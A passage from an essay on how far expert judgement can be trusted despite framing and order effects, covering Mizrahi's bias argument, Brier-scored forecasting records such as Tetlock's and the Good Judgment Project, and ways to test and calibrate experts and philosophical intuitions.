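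Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, disputes the first premise instead. Botting argues that when an expert says something tentatively, listeners should believe it at most tentatively, and that the expert's word may be an excellent reason to do so. Mizrahi answers that this confuses how confidently someone holds a belief with how well the evidence supports it. The two are different, but Botting is right that an expert's caution affects what counts as a mistake. A doctor who puts the chance of infection at 60 per cent has not made a mistake just because the patient turns out to be healthy. But caution does not prevent distortion. The physicians who estimated the chance of a urinary tract infection expressed their uncertainty as probabilities, and the order of the information still affected their estimates.

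### Mizrahi's argument from bias

Mizrahi's later paper adds an argument that treats immunity as a requirement.

1. An expert's judgement is evidence for a claim only if experts are not susceptible to the kinds of bias that affect novices.
2. Experts are susceptible to them.
3. So an expert's judgement is not evidence for the claim.

To avoid choosing only favourable studies, Mizrahi searched a database for articles containing the words "expert", "novice", "bias" and "judgment". Of the 21 articles found, 17 were about biases in experts and novices, and none reported that experts were immune. But the studies differed on how experts compared with novices. In one, experienced clinicians were less prone than students to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. In another, fingerprint experts were better than novices at resisting suggestions that two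 prints matched. In a third, psychologists gave too much weight to signs of illness, and the experts among them did so more than the novices.

These studies strongly support the second premise if it means that experts lack full immunity. They do not show that biases affect experts and novices equally, and showing that a bias exists is little help in estimating how many answers it makes wrong. A search for the word "bias" also tends to miss studies that measure how often experts are right.

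The first premise is false. Anna, for example, is susceptible to framing, yet her answer can turn even odds into 19 to 1. Mizrahi quotes with approval the philosopher Michael Devitt's remark that a source can be reliable without being infallible, which is hard to reconcile with the premise. Mizrahi also says that immunity would be a strong reason to think experts reliable, but Ben is immune to framing and wrong 30 per cent of the time. The bounds on accuracy for a given flip rate showed that the accuracy of someone who never flips could be as low as 0 or as high as 100 per cent.

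The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that believing experts are free of ordinary biases is a bad reason to trust them. People need evidence of accuracy instead. Mizrahi accepts that an appeal to an expert would be strong if most of that expert's opinions on the subject were correct, but doubts that records of such accuracy exist. The evidence on forecasters can test that doubt.

### When 95 per cent is not enough

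Anna is accurate enough for most single questions, but the philosopher Jennifer Nado has argued that inquiry resting on many judgements needs more than everyday reliability. Someone who misreads a clock is late once, but a philosopher who builds a theory on twenty judgements about cases may end up with a false theory if one of them is mistaken, because a single genuine counterexample refutes a claim about all cases.

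This is a demanding requirement. If each judgement has probability a of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all n are right is aⁿ.

| Accuracy of each judgement | All 10 right | All 20 right | All 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

A theory that needed all twenty of Anna's judgements to be right would therefore have only about a one-in-three chance of being soundly based. For a 90 per cent chance, each judgement would have to be about 99.5 per cent accurate. Someone who met both wordings equally often could not be that accurate, even with no other errors, if the wording changed their answer in more than 1 per cent of cases.

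The calculation applies only where every judgement must be right. When several judgements bear on the same question, having more of them can help. If five advisers as accurate as Anna made their mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong on only about one question in 860. A theory that only has to fit most cases can also survive a few mistaken verdicts.

The assumption that the mistakes are independent is also doubtful. If all twenty cases use the same misleading kind of wording, the mistakes will tend to occur together. This makes a flawless set of judgements more likely than the table suggests, but when the set goes wrong, many of the verdicts will be wrong in the same direction. A false theory may then fit the verdicts neatly, with no stray verdict to make the theorist suspicious.

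Philosophers can also remove some bad judgements before relying on the rest. Nado, quoted by Egler and Ross, credits philosophers with expertise in criticising judgements about cases and, where appropriate, rejecting them or explaining them away. If this raised accuracy from 95 to 97.5 per cent, the chance of getting all twenty cases right would rise from 36 to 60 per cent, a considerable improvement but still well short of what the theory needs. Egler and Ross add that Nado's own view of philosophical expertise does not support the expertise defence.

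### Errors on contested questions

An expert's overall accuracy can hide poor judgement on the questions for which people consult experts. Suppose Anna answers 1,000 questions, 100 of which are contested among experts. Her answers to the contested questions flip with framing or order, and she gets about half of them right. She gets the other 900 right, so her overall accuracy is about 95 per cent. But for a client with a contested question, her answer is no more reliable than a coin toss.

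In that situation Ben would be the better choice, if he is also right on 70 per cent of contested questions. More generally, if contested questions are a share c of the total and all of Anna's flips fall among them, her accuracy on them is 1 − 0.05/c. This is 75 per cent if a fifth of the questions are contested, and below Ben's 70 per cent if fewer than a sixth are.

Demaree-Cotton noted that framing seems to matter less where people have strong attitudes, which gives some reason to expect this kind of clustering. Contested questions also often lack clear feedback that would help experts learn from their mistakes. But the evidence is indirect, and settled opinions did not noticeably protect the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

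Clustering of mistakes in contested cases would be especially damaging to philosophical theories, because philosophers choose between theories by looking at cases where the theories disagree, and these tend to be contested. The judgement that torturing a child for fun is wrong cannot help them choose, since every serious moral theory implies it. If accuracy on contested cases were 75 per cent and mistakes were independent, the chance of judging all of even five such cases correctly would be about 24 per cent.

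The danger is smaller for most patients and clients, who usually consult experts about things the profession already knows, such as whether two common medicines are safe together. Seidel's question about who does not know the answer matters here, because an expert's good record on established facts is relevant when only the client does not know, but much less relevant when the experts are divided. If 60 per cent of experts answer yes and 40 per cent answer no, at most 60 per cent can be right, however well they have all done on easier questions.

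## Track records as evidence of reliability: the case of forecasters

Mizrahi doubted that records of experts' accuracy exist, and few professions do keep them. Forecasters are an exception, because they can write down a probability and later compare it with what happened. Their records show that some people forecast political events well year after year. Such a record is evidence of reliability even if wording and order affect the forecaster's judgement, as long as the scored questions resemble the ones that clients will ask.

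### Scoring a probability

One event can seldom prove a probability wrong. If someone gives rain a 70 per cent chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sensible. Errors become visible over many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so about 70 per cent of the events to which they give a 70 per cent chance should happen.

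A good forecaster is well calibrated and also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which days are more likely to be wet.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both abilities. For a question with several possible outcomes, it is

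Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the forecast probability of outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, use the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster gave him a 60 per cent chance of staying and a 40 per cent chance of going. He stayed, so the score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If he had gone, it would have been 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. (The chapter prints 0.16 and 0.36, which are half these sums and fit another common version of the score that runs from 0 to 1.)

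Someone who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates that a forecaster who is always 80 per cent confident and right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.32 on average. If both figures are 93 per cent, the average score falls to about 0.13.

The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The second term reflects uncertainty about the event, which the choice of q can't change. The first penalises misreporting and is zero only when q equals p. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives this as the reason for using such a score. Incentives at work can be different. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the same class, remarked that an analyst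 who says 100 per cent and is right becomes the person everyone consults.

### What a score reveals about framing and order effects

A score compares a judgement with an event, whatever led to the judgement. If the wording of a question pushes a forecaster away from the right probability, the score gets worse, as it would if the forecaster had misread the news. A good average over many questions therefore means that the forecaster's errors from all sources, including wording and order, were small in total. We can conclude this without showing that the forecaster is immune to either effect, or even measuring the flip rate. For example, Anna's 95 per cent accuracy already took into account the answers that changed with the wording.

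The formula for the expected score also shows how much a given shift worsens the score. If a forecaster's probabilities under two equivalent wordings differ by g, and each wording comes up half the time, the average Brier score will be at least g²/2 higher than if the forecaster had reported the right probability every time. The family physicians who read a patient's history first and those who read it last gave average estimates 8.2 percentage points apart. A shift of that size adds at least 0.003, which is very little on a scale where an uninformative answer scores 0.5. A shift of 40 points adds at least 0.08, enough to spoil an otherwise excellent record.

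This argument holds only if the scored questions vary in wording and order as much as the questions people will bring to the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster answers 95 per cent of a tournament's yes-or-no questions correctly, but 20 per cent of the answers would flip if the questions were worded as clients word them. Only 5 in every 100 of the tournament answers were wrong, so at least 15 of the 20 flips would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The forecaster would then be right only 75 to 85 per cent of the time with clients, and no one could detect the drop from the tournament record.

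Actual tournaments only partly meet the condition. Organisers try to write questions that pass the "clairvoyance test", as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues call it in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A clairvoyant could answer such a question without asking what it means. For example, organisers ask whether a country will officially declare that it has nuclear weapons, backed by evidence of a test explosion, rather than whether it will get the bomb. This makes scoring fair, but few clients word their questions so carefully.

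People can misread even a precisely worded question. Tetlock describes one that asked whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong political views read it as a question about whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The best forecasters realised that polonium could have got there in several ways, and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find evidence of polonium. A vaguer question about Arafat's death would be even easier to misread.

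The condition is easier to meet for the order of evidence. Tournament forecasters revise their probabilities as news arrives, and it arrives in whatever order events happen, much as it does for government advisers. Any error from giving too much weight to the latest report will therefore affect the forecasters' scores.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock built the first large track record of expert forecasts between 1987 and 2003, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions, which were on average only slightly more accurate than random guesses. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that the experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes of each event from 0 to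 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength at the next election. Listing all three outcomes probably limited framing effects, because the experts did not judge any one description of the future on its own.

Mizrahi relied on this result. The study found that specialists struggled to outperform either experts from other fields or simple extrapolation from past rates of change. Many people remember it as proof that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock and colleagues reject that summary and blame reviewers for exaggerating how badly the experts did. *Expert Political Judgment* calls the experts from other fields "dilettantes", which has led some readers to take them for amateurs. A researcher who worked on *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022),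 by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, checked the book and found that most of the comparison was between people with doctorates, and that undergraduates did far worse than either group.

The study gives good reason to doubt that knowing more about one country makes someone better at predicting its politics, but much less reason to think that education and general knowledge are useless. The scores also can't show why the experts did badly, because a poor score may come from framing, ignorance or events that nobody could have predicted.

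Kokotajlo reports that, among experts, the worst forecasters tended to be "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and the best tended to be "foxes", who combine many small ideas and doubt their own forecasts. Simple statistical rules did better than both groups.

Tetlock collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and he and his colleagues scored them up to 25 years later. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The result is tentative because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. Still, it is evidence against treating "political experts" as a group with a single level of reliability.

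### The Good Judgment Project

A much larger record comes from the tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to predict events such as changes of leader, international negotiations and epidemics. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won each year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

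The questions were fairly demanding. A participant told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 per cent, which partly answers the worry that easy questions can inflate an expert's record. But the record covers only short-term forecasts. All the teams answered the same questions, which according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) were about events a few weeks to several months ahead.

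*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 volunteers made about 199 events over two years. On average, their forecasts were on the correct side of 50 per cent on 75 per cent of days, compared with the 47 per cent expected by chance. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, were more open to evidence against their views, and updated their forecasts more often.

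Each year the project named the top 2 per cent of its forecasters superforecasters. In any large group, some people will do well by luck, so a high rank in one year is weak evidence of skill. If the rankings had been pure luck, about 2 per cent of the superforecasters would have kept their status the next year, but according to Kokotajlo, about 70 per cent did. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* adds that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on many subjects.

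Luck can't explain results like these, but they may reflect teamwork as well as individual skill. The project put superforecasters into elite teams, where they shared information and criticised one another's reasoning. In a separate experiment, the project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate. Some of the superforecasters' continuing success must therefore be due to teamwork. A client who consults a single superforecaster might get slightly worse forecasts than the record suggests.

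### The 30 per cent advantage over intelligence analysts

The project's most famous result, that superforecasters were about 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information, is probably wrong as stated. Tetlock traces it to a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited classified sources. The column compared the whole project, not just the superforecasters, with a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded on the outcomes of events. The margin was 25 or 30 per cent.

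A later paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues reported a similar comparison. The project's best method scored 0.15, about 35 per cent lower than the analysts' market, which scored 0.23. But in their review, technicalities and colleagues identify two problems with reading this as a victory for superforecasters.

The winning forecasts came from a formula that combined the latest forecasts of a large pool of volunteers, most of them ordinary forecasters rather than superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the comparison had no group made up only of superforecasters.

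The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project's formula gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result closer to 0 or 1, while the analysts' forecasts were combined through a market with few traders. When the project's volunteers used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 30 per cent may therefore be due to the formula, and nobody knows how the analysts would have scored with the same formula.

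It is also unclear how often the analysts were forecasting within their own fields. For example, a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The review found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. That study was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3 per cent. These points weaken the case for preferring a good generalist to a specialist, but they don't cast doubt on the superforecasters' own scores, which do not depend on the analysts.

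### Superforecasters on other tests of judgement

Good forecasters might have a knack for political questions, or they might have better judgement in general. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested this with two online surveys, six months apart, of superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates. The regular forecasters had competed in the same tournaments as the superforecasters, but alone and without training in probability. The undergraduates had no forecasting experience. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186 respectively. Fifty-two superforecasters and 35 regular forecasters took both.

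The surveys compared the groups on coherence (following the rules of logic and probability), consistency and discrimination, none of which measures accuracy about real events. Most of the coherence tests had a correct answer.

| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the evidence that can tell two suspects apart | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choose the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
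| Decline a medical test that can't affect treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Bayesian problem: cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Bayesian problem: engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Bayesian problem: die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Bayesian problem: cookies | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Bayesian problem: HIV | 78% | 49% | 44% |

In the cancer problem, 1 per cent of women of a certain age have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096), or about 7.8 per cent. An answer counted as correct if it was within one percentage point of the right one. The superforecasters did significantly better than both other groups on all five Bayesian problems, but most of them still got the cancer problem wrong. When superforecasters got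 a problem wrong, their answers were usually as far off as anyone else's.

Mellers and colleagues measured consistency and discrimination by asking participants to put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" in sentences about current events. Superforecasters put the two most extreme phrases further apart, which counted as better discrimination. They also gave narrower ranges of plausible meanings, averaging 20 points for "almost certain", compared with 28 and 33 points for the other groups in the first survey. Mellers and colleagues treat narrow ranges as a sign of consistency, but they are closer to precision, since a person could give a narrow range today and a different one tomorrow. Superforecasters were no better than anyone else on the other measure of consistency, which was whether the meaning of a phrase changed with the event it described.

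Scores on the three standards were only weakly correlated (0.08 to 0.39, with an average of 0.20), so a person's score on one did little to predict their score on another. A combined score was much better at separating superforecasters from the rest, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.60 in the two surveys. Correcting for the imprecision of the tests raised these to 0.73 and 0.84. Mellers and colleagues conclude that good judgement may be more unified than psychologists had thought. That may be so, but the superforecasters also differed from the other groups in education, practice and teamwork, and some had training in probability. Any of these could have improved several scores at once.

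The study did not test rewording or reordering, since nobody answered the same problem in two equivalent wordings and all participants did the tasks in the same order. It did, by accident, include a rough test of wording, because the HIV problem has the same structure as the cancer problem but gives numbers of people instead of percentages. In the HIV problem, 10 of 1,000 people have HIV and all 10 test positive, as do 40 of the others, so the answer is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. Success was higher than on the cancer problem by 38 points among superforecasters, 31 among regular forecasters and 33 among undergraduates. The HIV problem also has easier arithmetic, so presentation can't explain the whole difference, but these results give no sign that superforecasters depended less than the other groups on how a problem was presented.

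### Tests that varied the question

Mellers told the 2015 Edge class that superforecasters are "a little less sensitive to framing effects" than most people, a remark Kokotajlo quotes, but she gave no figures. Published experiments in which superforecasters answer reworded or reordered questions are hard to find, so the claim is at best a promising hint.

The closest experiment varied the time frame of a question. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that in early 2012 Mellers asked some forecasters how likely the Assad regime was to fall in the next three months, and others how likely it was to fall in the next six. Kahneman had predicted that people would weigh the arguments for and against a collapse and ignore the time frame.

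| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month figure implied by the three-month one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column assumes that the risk is the same in each three-month period. If the chance of collapse in one period is f, the chance over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. For the superforecasters, f was 15 per cent, so the chance over two periods is 1 − 0.85² = 28 per cent. Their answers came close to this, although nobody saw both versions of the question. Regular forecasters hardly responded to the time frame. This is an extreme example, and in Mellers's other tests regular forecasters responded, but too little.

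The experiment shows that superforecasters respond to a relevant detail, but it doesn't test framing, because the two questions are not equivalent. A regime has more time to fall in six months than in three, so the probability ought to change. A framing experiment would test whether superforecasters ignore irrelevant details, and a person could be good at one and bad at the other. Someone who reads every word closely will notice the time frame, but may also be quicker to notice whether the question is about a regime "falling" or "surviving".

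A good score can also hide a fault such as insensitivity to time. Tetlock and colleagues describe a forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 50 per cent over 5 years and 60 per cent over both 10 and 25 years. If the first figure is much too high, raising it too little for the longer periods may bring the later figures closer to the truth, because the two mistakes partly cancel. The forecaster's long-range score would then be better than the reasoning justifies, and might be worse on a different type of question.

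### When experience produces skill

Most experts have no Brier score, and a client may have to estimate their reliability from the conditions in which they learned. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out what those conditions are. The two psychologists came from opposing camps. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, and that it needs two things:

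- a regular environment, in which there are stable links between the signs an expert can observe and what happens next
- an opportunity to learn those links, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions when they look for infections. Klein's colleagues found nurses who could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though they could not at first say how. Predicting share prices fails the first condition, because any public information that could predict a price would already have changed it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he infected the patients by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

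They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well experienced members perform.

| Generally skilled | Generally poor | Skilled at some tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Chess masters, test pilots, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, insurance analysts, livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, photo interpreters | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Physicians, nurses, auditors |

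Kahneman and Klein think that people in most professions are good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A good record on one task is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same person. Clients also can't rely on how sure an expert sounds, because people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor.

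The article also concludes from Tetlock's 2005 results that long-term political forecasting is impossible. The Good Judgment Project does not refute this, because its questions were about events months away, not years. But specialists later succeeded in predicting nuclear proliferation, which suggests that "impossible" was too strong.

The second condition helps explain why a scored tournament could find skill where ordinary intelligence work had not. Intelligence analysts often learn late, or never, whether their judgements were right. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* reports that the US intelligence community did not systematically score its estimates at the time. The project's volunteers received a score for each question and could see what they had got wrong.

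Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that an expert is immune to framing. Professional golfers meet both, yet framing still adds strokes to their scores. Because the scores include those strokes, they remain a fair measure of skill on the course.

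## Judging experts when the right answer is unknown

Brier scores measure forecasters' accuracy by comparing their predictions with what happened. No similar measure exists for an ethicist's verdict or a judge's sentence, and doctors may never learn whether a difficult diagnosis was right. People can still test whether experts in these fields do some of the things that accuracy requires, such as giving similar answers to similar cases. They can also ask whether anyone would notice an expert's mistake, and change how they present cases to experts so that wording and order do less harm.

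### An index that needs no right answers

David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a test of this kind in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argue that an expert must discriminate, which means responding differently to different cases, and must also be consistent. Either is easy without the other. A judge who gives every thief six months is perfectly consistent, and one who picks sentences out of a hat will give different thieves different sentences. Weiss and Shanteau therefore combine the two in a ratio, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index:

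CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate it, an experimenter presents each case at least twice. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, measure both quantities with mean squares, a standard statistical measure of spread. For k cases that an expert judges twice each, these are

discrimination = 2 × Σ(average for the case − overall average)² / (k − 1)

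inconsistency = Σ(first answer − second answer)² / 2k

Suppose three doctors each estimate twice the chance of heart failure in the same three patients. The signs of the disease are weakest in patient 1 and strongest in patient 3.

| Doctor | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 20%, 30% | 50%, 60% | 80%, 90% | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |
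| David | 30%, 60% | 40%, 70% | 50%, 80% | 200 | 450 | 0.4 |
| Elena | 90%, 80% | 60%, 50% | 30%, 20% | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |

Clara's averages for the three patients are 25, 55 and 85 per cent, so her discrimination is 2 × (30² + 0² + 30²) / 2 = 1,800. Her two answers for each patient differ by 10 points, so her inconsistency is (10² + 10² + 10²) / 6 = 50. David scores badly because his answers vary more between repetitions than between patients.

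Elena reads every sign backwards and gives the highest estimate to the healthiest patient, yet she scores as well as Clara. A doctor whose estimates were all ten points too high would not score any lower either. Weiss and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good judgement, and acknowledge that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also score highly.

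Weiss and colleagues tested the index on two tasks with known answers. Twenty students did sums in their heads under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target. The correlation between rank on the index and rank for accuracy was 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers. The golf result is impressive because the index was calculated only from how far each ball travelled, without using the target's position. In the arithmetic task, the index agreed much more closely (0.86) with a measure of how well each student's answers rose and fell with the correct ones, which ignores constant errors. So the index seems to detect erratic judges well but biased ones poorly. An ethicist like Elena might never find out that her judgements are biased, though a golfer like her is unlikely because golfers see where their putts stop.

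Results from other fields are mixed. In simulated air traffic control, scores fell when there were more aircraft to handle, and kept rising with training after the number of accidents had stopped falling. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins found no relationship between flight experience and scores when people rated the risk in weather scenarios. The scores of qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students did not differ significantly. Experience may not improve this kind of judgement, or the index may not measure what pilots learn.

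The index also misses framing effects if the experimenter repeats each case in the same words, because the wording then influences both answers equally. Rewording the case the second time solves this problem. A doctor who answered 15, 45 and 75 per cent to one wording and 35, 65 and 95 per cent to the other would have the same averages as Clara but score only 9.

### Repeated cases in general practice

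Real doctors are less consistent than Clara. In 1998 the Swedish researcher Ylva Skånér and two colleagues asked 27 general practitioners to estimate the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases based on real patients. Five of the cases appeared twice. Mellers and colleagues report that the two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other in 62 per cent of the repeats and 11 to 20 points apart in 25 per cent. In the other 13 per cent, or about 18 of 135 pairs, they differed by more than 20 points. The doctors had the same facts in the same words both times, so the differences were random variation.

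*Diagnosing heart failure in primary health care* (Skånér, 2004) nevertheless describes the doctors as consistent and emphasises how widely they differed from one another. Both descriptions fit the figures, since most repeat judgements were close and a minority were far apart. But for a patient near the threshold for treatment, a 20-point change between repeats could determine whether they are treated.

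A follow-up experiment used cases that cardiologists had diagnosed after thorough investigation, so Skånér could also measure accuracy. Accuracy varied widely between individuals, but not between general practitioners, cardiologists and medical students as groups. The most accurate third of participants relied mainly on the size of the patient's heart. Others gave more weight to congestion in the lungs or weighted the evidence more evenly, and a doctor could follow either less accurate strategy with perfect consistency.

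When experimenters have no confirmed diagnosis, they often use the experts' consensus instead. In Weiss and colleagues' two tasks, closeness to the group's average answer correlated with accuracy more strongly than the index did, at 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf. But a group can agree on a wrong answer. In *General practitioners' reasoning when considering the diagnosis heart failure*, 15 doctors judged six of the earlier cases and were right 61 per cent of the time. Eleven of them diagnosed heart failure in one patient who did not have it, and only three correctly ruled it out. An assessor who took the majority's answer as the truth would have marked those three wrong.

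### Galileo's telescope

Cardiologists could settle the heart-failure cases with further tests. The philosopher Robert Cummins (1998) argues in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* that no test can settle whether an intuition is correct. Philosophers adjust their theories to fit their judgements about cases, and sometimes reject a judgement that fits badly, much as scientists do with theories and observations. But scientists can also calibrate their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, critics could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper reply was to point the telescope at objects of known size and shape and see what distortions it introduced.

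Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, describes Cummins's requirements for a similar check on intuition. The check must give access to what the intuitions are about without relying on intuition or anything else that needs calibrating, and it must go beyond cases on which everyone already agrees. Experts' intuitions don't qualify, because nobody has calibrated those either. A complete theory of justice might qualify, but anyone who had one could work out the answers from it. Cummins concludes that philosophers can calibrate intuition "only when it is not needed".

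Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail the same test. An optician relies on their own eyes to check a patient's vision. A colleague may have checked the optician's eyes, but the chain of checks has to start with eyes that nobody has tested. One could use touch to check sight, but touch would need calibrating too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if circular defences are never acceptable, nobody can defend perception, memory or introspection, and the result is scepticism about everything. Sosa (2006), in *Scepticism about intuition*, similarly doubts that scepticism about intuition is any more reasonable than scepticism about our other faculties.

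The objection succeeds against the demand for a completely independent check, but it does not show that intuition deserves as much trust as eyesight. Some circular defences are worthless. A crystal ball's own answers, for example, give us no reason to trust it. When sight and touch agree about the shape of a cup, their agreement is some evidence that both are reliable, because they depend on different organs and could easily have disagreed.

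In 2012 Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues suggested a weaker form of calibration, in which an investigator checks an instrument on part of its range and uses a theory of how it works to extend the result to the rest. For example, Galileo's telescope gave accurate views of towers on Earth, and an understanding of lenses would give some reason to trust its views of the Moon. Weinberg and colleagues thought philosophers lacked a suitable theory for inferring the reliability of philosophical intuitions from that of everyday ones.

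Irikefe replies that people use the same everyday abilities to judge real and imaginary cases. If they can usually tell whether a neighbour has been cruel, they should also be able to judge imaginary cases that could easily happen in the real world. Irikefe leaves it to experiments to confirm this for each case, which is wise because the order of trolley cases changes people's judgements about them, even though a runaway trolley breaks no laws of nature.

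### Detecting and correcting errors

In 2007 Weinberg had proposed asking how well a practice can detect and correct its own errors. A source of evidence with this capacity is "hopeful" in Weinberg's terminology. Perrin, in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*, lists the four conditions:

- Other sources can corroborate its results, as touch can corroborate sight.
- It gives the same results at different times and to different people.
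- People can tell when it is likely to go wrong, as they can with eyesight in a dark room.
- Scientists can explain how it works.

Weinberg argues that philosophers' use of intuition does badly by these standards. For instance, philosophers have no standard way to report how sure they are of an intuition and no clear idea of which cases are too strange to judge.

Perrin replies that perception does little better. A colour-blind person and a friend can disagree about the colour of a fire engine. People also trusted their eyes for thousands of years before anyone could explain vision, so trust can't require an explanation. Perrin concludes that the standard leads to the same general scepticism as Cummins's demand.

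These examples would refute a rule that every source must fully meet all four conditions, but the capacity to correct errors comes in degrees. A test for colour blindness can explain the disagreement about the fire engine. Perrin anticipates this reply and answers that Weinberg has not shown perception to be more coherent than intuition. Even so, the third condition is particularly hard for intuition to meet. People usually notice that a room is dark, but they don't notice that the previous case has changed their view of the current one, and being told to reflect did not help philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. Weinberg has since softened the principle, so that a practice needs more error correction when its evidence is more likely to be wrong and when its conclusions are more sensitive to a single mistake.

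One way to contain the scepticism is to limit the challenge to far-fetched cases. Horvath (2022) points out in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* that it is hard to separate ordinary from far-fetched cases without being arbitrary. He suggests that critics could instead single out judgements by how philosophers use them, for example to establish what is possible or necessary, but regards the debate as unresolved.

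Weinberg's approach has the practical advantage of applying to a whole practice, including the people who check the experts. Philosophers may be unable to notice an order effect in their own judgements, but an experimenter can detect it by giving two groups the same cases in different orders. Courts and hospitals can build similar checks into their work.

### Procedures that reduce the effect of a frame

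One such procedure is to have experts judge a case under both descriptions. If a doctor recommends surgery after reading the survival rate but not after reading the death rate, the case needs another look. This helps, but some people who see both versions of the disease problem still choose differently in each.

If the judgements are numerical, one can also average the answers from the different orders. In the diagnosis experiment on family physicians, the two orders produced average estimates of 50.9 and 59.1 per cent, so the midpoint is 55 per cent. If the correct probability were 55 per cent, averaging would remove the error. If it were 40 per cent, both estimates would be too high, and the midpoint would be 15 points off.

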